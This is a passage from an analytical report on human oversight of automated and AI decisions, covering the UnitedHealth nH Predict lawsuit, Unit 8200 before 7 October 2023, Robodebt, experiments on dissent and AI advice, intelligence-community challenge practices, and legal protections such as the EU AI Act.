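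In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with two claims based on their insurance contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, so the main question now is whether the company kept that promise.

The families asked for internal records, and the company objected to many of the requests. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled largely for the families. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to produce documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, records of the model's development, and material from the internal board that reviews the company's use of AI. The company must also hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records, going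 back to November 2017, for the case managers and physicians who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. Elkins refused to extend the order for staff records to all naviHealth employees. She also did not require the company to produce the model's source code or data, so the families may learn much about how the company treated its staff but be unable to test the model themselves.

Elkins mentioned an October 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase cannot be attributed to the model, because the insurer brought in a new contractor at about the same time and the pandemic disrupted nursing homes soon afterwards. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong.

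The order settles only which documents might be relevant. Elkins wrote that the parties could argue later whether nH Predict determines coverage. A further order, *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), gave the company until 20 May to finish producing the records that include staff discipline. Companies usually give such records to the other side's lawyers, and outsiders see them only if somebody files them in open court.

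The families now argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance, because a policy under which AI decides claims is worth less than the one they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to raise the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed the company to raise it and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. Three days after the order, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations. It also pointed out that the court had not certified a class, meaning that the families cannot yet sue on behalf of other members.

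As of early October 2026, nobody has proved that naviHealth's physicians let the model decide, that they wrongly refused care to any particular share of patients, or that the company punished staff for sound disagreements. The lawsuit may end without answering these questions. A contract can require a physician to make the decision, but it is much harder to require her to judge independently. If a physician opened each file and signed each refusal, a court could find that UnitedHealth had kept its promise, even if she had agreed with the model almost every time.

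### Unit 8200 before October 2023

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence division, collects and analyses intercepted communications. At the end of 2024, the Washington Post published an investigation of the unit's use of AI, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in February 2021, had written a book arguing that within five years technology could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages.

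The claims that bear on dissent come from only a few people each.

| Claim about Unit 8200 | Whom the newspaper cites |
|---|---|
| Its leaders cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining | Three people |
| By October 2023, 60% of its staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice as many as ten years earlier | One person |
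| Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or a model | Two former senior officials |
| An audit found that language software was less accurate than a human officer | Two people |
| The emphasis on technology weakened junior analysts' access to top commanders | Two former senior military leaders |

Several of these people had held senior posts and could have seen what they described. They may also have lost an argument with Sariel, or wanted to explain a disaster that happened while they or their friends were in charge. Sariel declined to comment. The army told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and that an officer had to approve every recommendation. Neither point addresses the claims about staff.

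The removal of leaders "considered resistant to AI" sounds like marginalisation, but the phrase could cover people who refused to use any new software or people who reported specific faults in it. The Arabic software apparently misunderstood slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one person told the newspaper that the system could not distinguish the two meanings. The article doesn't establish which kind of leader Sariel removed, or whether anyone checked their objections first.

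The unmarked reports are a clearer problem. Analysts could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but their commanders had no sign that it was a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official said, adding that even the person preparing a report might not have known the difference. Without a label showing which findings came from a model, a commander could not know when to ask about the model's weaknesses, and an analyst who disputed a finding might not know whether she was contradicting a colleague or software.

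Unit 8200 also had an unusual protection for dissent, which the former leaders called a "culture of warning". Junior analysts could bypass their immediate superiors and brief senior commanders. If that access did shrink, an analyst's objection would have had to get past every manager in between, including any whose careers depended on the new systems.

### Whether AI contributed to the surprise of 7 October

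Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took the army by surprise. Two former senior commanders told The Washington Post that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason the army was unprepared. They pointed to an experienced analyst in the intelligence unit who had uncovered Hamas's plans for the attack but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

The New York Times had reported on the same warnings in November 2023. Israeli officials had obtained a detailed Hamas invasion plan, which they code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In July 2023, the analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza read her warning and dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

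She recognised the threat and put her warning in writing, so her disagreement got past the first two points where it could have been lost. An officer read the warning and rejected it. No published account describes a model that rated an attack as unlikely, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The former commanders claim more broadly that enthusiasm for technology had left people like her with less influence.

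The main rival explanation is that senior officers were sure they understood Hamas. In its own findings, published in February 2025, the army concluded that it had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out an invasion on this scale, and that officers had treated the attack plan as unrealistic. Officers who believed this could have dismissed the analyst even if she had got her meeting. The night before the attack supports this explanation, because senior commanders, including the chief of staff, discussed unusual signs from Gaza in the hours before dawn but misjudged them and did not put the border on full alert.

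The army also ignored warnings from soldiers outside Unit 8200. Young observers, most of them women, watched the Gaza border through cameras and reported for months that Hamas was training near the fence. The unit's reorganisation cannot explain why their superiors dismissed these reports, though the observers' rank, age and sex might. AI played no part in a very similar surprise in October 1973, when Israel's intelligence chiefs discounted warnings of an Egyptian and Syrian attack because they were convinced that Egypt was not ready for war.

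Politics may have mattered too. Successive Israeli governments had allowed Qatari money into Gaza and issued permits for Gazans to work in Israel, believing this would keep Hamas quiet, and by October 2023 the army had moved forces to the West Bank. An analyst who insisted that Hamas was about to invade was contradicting national policy as well as her superiors. The army had no authority to judge the politicians' decisions in its inquiry. In November 2025, an outside panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's investigations into its own conduct and found several of them inadequate.

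These explanations partly overlap with the one about AI. Blaise Misztal, an American policy expert whom the Israeli army briefed on its AI in 2021, told The Washington Post that Israeli officers believed their sensors gave them a very good picture of events inside Gaza. Commanders who think they can see everything may be more confident that no attack is coming and less interested in an analyst who says otherwise. AI could have strengthened an existing mistaken belief.

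On this evidence, the emphasis on AI may have contributed to the failure, but it was probably not the main cause. To support a stronger conclusion, an investigator would need to find warnings that the old Unit 8200 would have passed to senior commanders but the new one did not, and show that commanders would have acted on them. The published evidence includes the case of one analyst who failed to get a meeting, but does not show whether she would have got one five years earlier.

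### Robodebt and the legal advice that officials set aside

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that used a simple calculation rather than AI to claim that people had received too much in welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

Welfare payments in Australia depend on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office often held only an annual figure. Robodebt divided this figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person did not explain the difference, for instance with payslips that might be several years old, the department could treat the average as the person's actual income and demand repayment.

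A simplified example shows the flaw. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights, and correctly claims the full benefit of A$500. Her yearly income of A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight when averaged over 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the calculation produces:

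alleged debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The claimant owes nothing. Her reports and the tax figure are both right, so the error does not come from bad data or a programming fault. Anyone with irregular work was at risk, and many benefit claimants have irregular work.

Staff had sometimes used averages before, but they had also checked with employers. Automation removed most of that checking and raised the number of cases from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government eventually accepted that it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

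In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. Early in 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the law might have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet shortly afterwards stated that no change was necessary. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice differed. Morrison rejected this finding.

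More warnings followed in 2017. Early that year Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, wrote to the head of her department to explain how it was producing wrong debts. Senior officials replied, but the scheme continued. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that year that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the department did not appeal and kept sending demands to everybody else. Later that year the government did not renew Carney's appointment, after nearly forty years on the tribunal and its predecessor. The timing suggests a connection with his rulings but does not prove one.

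In 2018, the Department of Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for its opinion. The firm concluded in a draft that averaging alone did not provide a lawful basis for a debt. The department did not act on the draft or have it finalised. The government stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, after the solicitor-general, its chief adviser on constitutional law, had concluded that the practice was unlawful and a case had reached the Federal Court.

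The officials who defended Robodebt had chosen the calculation themselves and had not been taken in by a computer's recommendation, so it would be wrong to call this automation bias. They had promised the government large savings from the calculation, and they worked in a political climate hostile to people suspected of cheating the welfare system. Responsibility was also split between the department that ran the scheme and another that looked after the law. The commission criticised officials who had been too ready to give ministers the answer they wanted.

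Robodebt is still useful evidence about automated decisions because it lasted for more than four years even though anybody could understand its calculation and show by hand that it was wrong. Critics of AI often blame the difficulty of seeing how a model works, and a nurse arguing with nH Predict faced that difficulty, but making a system easier to explain does not ensure that those in charge will listen to objections.

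### What evidence under oath adds

Former naviHealth employees spoke to reporters despite fearing legal consequences, and one Israeli soldier did so even though describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. People who take such risks may be braver or angrier than their colleagues, or may have seen worse. Reporters rarely hear from those who received the warnings, because they have strong reasons to decline, as Sariel did.

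The Robodebt commission could compel people to appear and departments to produce their files. It heard more than 100 witnesses, including former ministers and department heads, and lawyers could show witnesses old emails and ask what they had done about them. This is how the public learned what became of the legal advice. A journalist with a leaked copy of the Clayton Utz draft could have shown that the warning existed, but the department could have replied that the draft was preliminary or that officials had acted on it in some other way, and outsiders could not have checked.

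The testimony is incomplete, because several senior witnesses told the commission under oath that they could not remember important events. It is also skewed towards warnings that proved correct, because governments set up such inquiries mainly after disasters. The commission's files contain little about cases in which lawyers in the same departments doubted other schemes and were wrong.

UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict rests on sworn declarations by its staff, but the oath adds little until they can be questioned at a trial, which has not yet happened. The discipline records that Elkins ordered the company to produce would allow a stricter check. It would strongly support what Lynch and the others described if case managers who often asked for longer stays received more warnings than colleagues with similar patients and equally good paperwork. If they did not, the company's account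 would be much more believable.

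## Procedures that bring disagreement into the decision

The Israeli analyst and the Australian government lawyers put their warnings in writing, and their superiors set the warnings aside. Some procedures are meant to make warnings harder to set aside, and others to prompt disagreement that would otherwise never form. Psychologists have tested some of them in experiments. Intelligence agencies have used others for decades without measuring their effect, and several that deal specifically with AI are only proposals.

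| Procedure | Point at which it could save a disagreement | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts record a judgement before seeing the model's | Forming it | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| A colleague argues against the favoured answer on assignment | Forming and voicing it | Many experiments, mostly without AI |
| An AI system argues against the group | Forming and voicing it | A few recent experiments |
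| An AI system passes on an objection anonymously | Voicing it, and avoiding punishment for it | One small experiment, in which it backfired |
| The report prints the dissent | Getting it considered | Long use, but no controlled test |
| A separate team or office challenges the answer | Getting it considered | Long use, but no controlled test |
| Labels show which findings came from a model | Forming it and getting it considered | Proposed for intelligence, with some related medical evidence |
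| The office scores disputes afterwards | Getting later objections considered, and judging objectors fairly | Common in forecasting, but untested for disputes with a model |

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

If the shipping office's software hid the model's rating until the analyst had entered her own, the model's "low" rating for the port could not influence her first impression of the boatshed message. The office would also have a record of what she thought, which it lacks under the four o'clock rule.

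Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions that were wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

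When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion right away picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8%. In the three slower designs, these figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

Overall, participants were about as accurate with the slower designs as with the immediate suggestion, finding the right ingredient 57% and 56% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the slower designs lowered accuracy when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%), which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. The three slower designs did not differ significantly, and the main figures combine them, so the experiment cannot show how much answering first achieves by itself.

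Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that helped them most, though the evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. Participants found the slower designs more complex but wanted to use them frequently almost as much (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and the difference could be chance. The claim rests mainly on correlations, in which people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If an office let its analysts vote on the software, they might therefore choose the version that helps them least when the model is wrong.

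Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, examined people's first and final judgements separately. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the guilt of three defendants as high, medium or low, using seven witness statements for each. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and in the third case it contradicted the witnesses. In that case, 66% of participants who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

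Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating and could revise their verdicts. Only 43% of them were then right, compared with 34% of the people who had responded to the AI straight away, and this difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong answer. Far more, 67 of the 150, settled on "medium", halfway between the AI and the witnesses.

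Answering first therefore left a record of correct judgements but did not stop some people from abandoning them. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 gave the right verdict before seeing the AI's, and 32 gave it at the end. If an office kept only the final verdicts, a reviewer would not see the correct judgements that people had abandoned. But the first judgements were less accurate in the two cases where the AI was right. Of those who judged first, 35% got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the AI's ratings. The first judgement is most useful for identifying cases that need review, and an office that simply acted on it would lose good advice from the AI.

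Other experiments have found mixed effects on final decisions. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicting defendants' behaviour were most accurate if they made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Writing an answer down may make people more attached to it.

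Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear advantage to either consulting the AI first or working alone first. Seventy US physicians worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who started with the AI's analysis scored 85%, those who started alone scored 82%, and physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better by about nine percentage points. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the analysis they saw was usually good.

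The trial also revealed a problem with the AI's independence from the physicians. Some physicians worked alone first, then pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case before considering them. In a small sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the AI had not received a physician's answers. The office therefore has to hide the analyst's judgement from the model until the model has produced its own, as well as hiding the model's rating from the analyst.

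An analyst's first judgement is more informative if she also records how confident she is in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers conflicted with an AI's. The less confident they were, the more likely they were to switch to the AI's answer. Weak doubts are therefore the most likely to be missing from final answers, although several independent weak doubts about the same case can add up to strong evidence.

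The procedure can also become a formality. The analyst has thirty other ports to cover and could enter "low" for all of them without opening a message, then wait for the model's ratings. An office short of time might do better to ask for a first judgement on only a few ports, chosen at random each day.

### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the favoured answer, whatever they believe. Janis recommended it as a protection against groupthink. It gives a person permission to object, so it could help when an analyst is deciding whether to speak. The arguments might also raise new doubts.

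In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. It led to better decisions than the "expert approach", in which people received a recommendation that nobody criticised. The shipping office's practice is close to the expert approach, so the result supports assigned criticism, though it does not show that assigned criticism is as good as real disagreement.

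In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a group member who sincerely held a minority view with members assigned to play devil's advocate. Some advocates argued for a position they held, some argued against their own position, and others had views that the group did not know. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better thinking than any of the three kinds of advocate, including the kind who believed what they argued, so the assignment itself apparently weakened the effect.

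Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also found that a member who really disagreed reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. They put participants into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had started out preferring the same option, and in others, one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real dissent seems to have reduced the bias partly by making groups less confident.

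These experiments mostly measured how people thought and what information they looked for, which may not translate into more accurate decisions. But there is also a statistical reason to give more weight to a sincere objection. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the analyst objects in 80% of the cases where the model is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. Her objection therefore multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by four:

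(1 ÷ 9) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 4 ÷ 9

The probability rises from 10% to 31%. A devil's advocate objects whether the model is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the objection itself does not change the odds. His colleagues know this, so only the content of his arguments can change their minds.

A manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but he may be able to find an analyst who already does. If ten analysts have recorded their judgements before seeing the model's, he can ask the one who wrote "medium" to explain her reasoning, and has less need to ask someone who wrote "low" to play devil's advocate. Assigning a devil's advocate is more useful when nobody disagrees. The main danger of doing so is that the manager holds a ten-minute debate, records that he considered the opposing case, and changes nothing.

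### AI systems that argue with the group

A language model can play devil's advocate, which spares analysts the career risk of doing it themselves. Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin, who had found that groups relied on AI more than individuals did, tested this role in 2024. Groups made decisions using one AI's recommendation while a language model raised objections. The four versions of the language model differed in whether they objected to the AI's recommendation or to the majority's opinion, and in whether they replied to group members. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the versions objecting to the AI's recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. The objections usually did not make the task feel like much more work.

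Córdova, Chiang and colleagues found in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) that a language model can also help groups pool facts that only one member knows. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about three job candidates. After each message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, GPT-5 sent that kind of message. In some groups everyone saw these messages, and in others each member received private ones. The model did not know which candidate was best.

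Fifteen of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the best candidate without the model, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with it. The figure with the model was the same for public and private messages. Groups that received public messages mentioned an average of 2.3 of the best candidate's privately known strengths, while groups without the model mentioned 1.7.

Because the model did three things, nobody can tell how much the devil's advocacy contributed. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the model made groups much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping people agree, which would not be evidence that the model protects dissent. The experiment also did not test whether people would challenge a default, because no AI had recommended a candidate.

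Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, created a situation closer to an office. Each of their 24 groups of Korean participants had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors, who believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. All the groups held one discussion without AI. In a second discussion, half the groups had a language model that raised a counterargument every eight turns. The other half had the same model, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell when an objection came from someone in the group.

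The counterarguments alone seemed to help. Juniors felt less marginalised than without AI, and were more satisfied with both the discussion and the decision. One said that the model's disagreement made them feel less conspicuous. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) quotes a junior saying almost the same thing, so both papers probably draw on the same discussions.

The anonymous channel had the opposite effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, juniors who had it rated their psychological safety (how safe they felt to disagree) at 3.17, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without AI. Their average rating for feeling marginalised was 4.42, compared with 3.46. Interviews suggest this was because seniors found it easy to dismiss a message from software. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose argument had gone into the message then watched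 the group ignore it and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers.

Only twelve juniors used each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether either version improved decisions. The groups' final choices matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Feeling less alone is good for junior analysts, but it does not mean the report will include their evidence.

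### Dissent in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies use a simpler method, printing the dissent for decision-makers to read. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, sets the standards for analysis in US intelligence agencies. Its 2015 revision requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They must also tell readers about significant differences of judgement, such as those between agencies.

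National intelligence estimates, which present the US intelligence agencies' joint view, have long carried dissents, often as footnotes. A well-known example is in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. Both the bureau and experts at the Department of Energy doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

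The dissent was correct and printed in the estimate, but the United States went to war anyway. Part of the problem was that a public version of the estimate, released the same month, said only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. It did not name the bureau or include its broader doubts, and readers could not tell that the dissenters on the tubes included the government's main experts on enriching uranium. Many policymakers had also made up their minds about Iraq for other reasons, and a footnote could not have changed their views.

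The bureau accepted the estimate's mistaken judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A reader who trusted the bureau on everything because its dissent was right would have been misled about those weapons, which is a reason to judge a dissent by its evidence on the point in dispute.

Printing a dissent helps only at the third of the four points, after someone has disagreed and been willing to say so. It also works better for agencies than for individuals. The State Department's bureau had its own director and staff, and was represented when the agencies met. If an analyst's agency overrules her before that meeting, her dissent may not appear in the estimate.

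### Team B, Israel's review office and Britain's "reasonable challenge"

Some governments have given the job of disagreeing to a separate team. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the same intelligence on the Soviet Union as the agency's own analysts. The best-known panel, Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It concluded that the agency had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. The official estimates became more pessimistic, though historians disagree about how much Team B contributed to the change.

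Critics say that Team B was wrong about many specific weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It also suggested that the lack of evidence for a new way of detecting submarines might mean that the Soviets had already deployed one in secret. That reasoning treats finding nothing as evidence of a threat, so no observation could count against it. Pipes and his defenders replied that the panel's real subject was Soviet intentions, and that it was right to say Soviet planners thought about winning a nuclear war while American analysts assumed they only wanted to deter one. The number of bombers the Soviets built doesn't settle whether Team B was right about their intentions.

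The organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did, so the members' disagreement was sincere, but everyone could predict its direction. A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan or judgement. If the shipping office staffed one only with people who thought its threat ratings were too low, the team would recommend raising the ratings of many ports and lowering none.

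After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a permanent review department whose officers write papers arguing against the prevailing assessment. People often call it the devil's advocate office, or *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". The department can send its papers directly to the most senior officials, so a middle manager can't stop them.

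The office existed in October 2023 and did not prevent a similar surprise. This is weak evidence that the office is useless, because outsiders would hear little about an attack that its papers had helped to prevent. It does show that direct access to commanders is not enough when they are confident of their own view. Readers also expect an office with a duty to disagree to object whatever the evidence, as they would with any devil's advocate. The office could partly avoid this problem by saying which of its papers it believes.

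Britain has tried to make challenge part of everybody's job. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence responded to Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on the Iraq war with a handbook, *The Good Operation*. It says that anyone can challenge in the interest of good decisions, advises on how to make a "reasonable challenge", and recommends red teams, outside opinions and wargames. In 2022 the ministry set up an office for "net assessment and challenge". The guidance is sensible, but permission to challenge doesn't oblige anyone to answer. It would help the shipping analyst decide to file her objection, but the head of the desk might still not read it.

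None of these practices has had anything like a controlled trial. One would be hard to run because countries face few decisions about war, and a government would not want to use the half of its estimates that it knew had not been properly challenged. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the famous ones are mostly failures.

### Proposals for AI in intelligence work

Two sets of proposals would extend these practices to AI recommendations. Neither includes a test of its measures, although earlier experiments are relevant to some of them.

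One set of procedures for decisions about going to war has three parts. The first is education, so that analysts and political leaders know what a model's training data may leave out. It could include role-playing games, commissioned fiction about possible failures, and short expert briefings just before important meetings. The second is a "challenge function", in which red teams or other AI systems question a model's recommendation. A US intelligence research agency is developing software to criticise analysts' draft reports and suggest evidence they have overlooked. The third is a set of institutional changes, including visible support from senior leaders and a record of who contributed to each judgement. A red team also needs to be close enough to decision-makers to influence them, but not so close that it adopts the assumptions it should question.

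The other set, from June 2026, is for US intelligence agencies. It would require reports to separate AI contributions from human ones and to describe the prompts used. It would also strengthen requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. Agencies would use several models alongside human judgement, train analysts in the limits of AI, and audit cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

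Training has the most direct evidence, but the result is mixed. In Skitka and colleagues' study of two-person crews, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Supporters of training admit that it may also make analysts overconfident. Consulting several models may produce the same mistakes repeatedly. Mandatory devil's advocacy is probably better than no criticism but worse than finding someone who really disagrees.

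If the proposed audits cover only cases where AI led to a mistake, investigators will find analysts who should have objected but none whose objections were wrong, so they will recommend more objections after every audit. A fair audit would also have to cover cases where the model was right and an analyst wanted to overrule it.

### Labels that show where a finding came from

A provenance label shows whether a person or a model produced a finding. Unit 8200's reports reportedly had no such labels. If the shipping analyst knows that "low" came from the model rather than the colleague who covers the port, she can check whether the model received the boatshed message.

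In a related medical study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. The researchers disclosed the source of the first reading in a random selection of cases and hid it in the rest. The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as one from another radiologist. This is some evidence that doctors don't always defer to machines, but it doesn't show how labelling the source affects their decisions, because the source was hidden in many of the cases. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot.

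Labels can also make people dismiss good evidence. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the seniors knew which messages came from the AI, and some ignored them for that reason, even though those messages could include a junior colleague's real objection. A commander who distrusted software might also ignore a correct warning, so a label should probably come with the model's record on similar questions.

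An "AI" label will also become less informative as more analysts use AI. If it becomes normal for a model to draft a paragraph, an analyst to rewrite half of it, and another model to check it against tradecraft standards, nearly every report will carry the label. Readers mainly need to know who made the key judgement, what evidence they had, and whether anyone reached it independently.

### Scoring disputes afterwards

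Most of these procedures produce disagreement without showing whether it was sound. The head of the shipping desk rejects an objection, the report goes out, and usually nobody returns to the case. The analyst doesn't learn whether she was too suspicious, the head of the desk whether he was too dismissive, or the software team what the model missed. If the office went back and scored disputed cases, all three could improve.

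The office would have to record enough at the time for somebody to check later. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests that for every important choice, people and AI systems should record what would have made them choose differently. The analyst might write that she would accept "low" if nobody had rented the boatshed, and the head of the desk might write that he would raise the rating if a second source mentioned the men. A third person could then test both statements. Lumbroso's proposal is mainly about people who delegate programming to AI, and he illustrates it with his own projects but doesn't test it in an experiment.

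It is also better to ask for a probability than for a simple objection. Let p be someone's estimate of the probability that the model's rating is wrong, and let the outcome be 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. A standard measure called the Brier score is then:

score = (p − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and over many cases people get the best average by stating what they really believe.

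In the earlier example, an analyst objected 40 times in a year and was right in about 12 of those cases. Suppose she wrote in each objection that there was a 30% chance the model was wrong, while the model's own estimate was 10%.

| | Analyst | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability that the rating is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Score in each of the 12 cases where it was wrong | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Score in each of the 28 cases where it was right | 0.09 | 0.01 |
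| Average score over the 40 cases | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Her average score is better than the model's even though she lost most of the disputes, because she had said she would probably lose each one and had accurately estimated how many she would win. If the rating had been wrong in only 4 of the 40 cases, she would have scored 0.13 and the model 0.09, and the office would have good reason to give her objections less weight. This method can therefore distinguish useful dissenters from careless ones.

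Forecasting tournaments use such scores, and the British government has run one in which about 1,300 civil servants answered strategic questions. An office that scored disputes between its analysts and a model would face extra difficulties. With only forty cases, luck could strongly affect the results. Where extra guards may have deterred an attack, the scorer would have to judge the evidence that emerged later. The scorer also should not know which estimate came from the analyst and which from the model.

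The office also has to score cases where its analysts and the model agree. In the example with 1,000 cases, they agree on 740 and are both wrong on 20 of those. If the office checked 100 of the agreed cases at random, it would expect to find about three errors. If it found ten, the analysts might be copying the model, or both might be relying on the same bad source.

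## Protections for the person who disagrees

An office that scores how its disputes turn out may take a year to learn that an analyst's objections were valuable, which won't help her if her manager has already reassigned her. Rules can protect her sooner. Authority to override lets her depart from the model's recommendation, a channel for dissent lets her take her disagreement to someone who must consider it, and protection from reprisal limits what her employer can do to her afterwards.

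A person can have one of these protections without the others. The shipping analyst has a channel because she can file an objection, but she lacks authority because only the head of the desk can change the rating. Most rules on human oversight of AI give people authority and little else, while older dissent systems in the US government offer a channel without authority.

| Rule | Authority to override | Channel to be heard | Protection from reprisal |
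|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for people overseeing high-risk systems | Yes | No | Only for reporting breaches of the law |
| EU Platform Work Directive, for people overseeing a gig-work company's algorithms | Yes | Partly, through a regular evaluation | Yes |
| California's AB 1979, for clinicians | Yes | No | No |
| California's AB 2575, for clinicians (vetoed) | Yes | No | Yes, but hard to prove |
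| Right to Override Act, for US clinicians and health insurers' reviewers (a bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US State Department's Dissent Channel | No | Yes | On paper |
| US nuclear regulator's Differing Professional Opinion programme | No | Yes | On paper |
| US intelligence agencies' ombudsman | No | Yes | Weak |

### What the EU AI Act gives an overseer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that the person overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. The companies must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too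 heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

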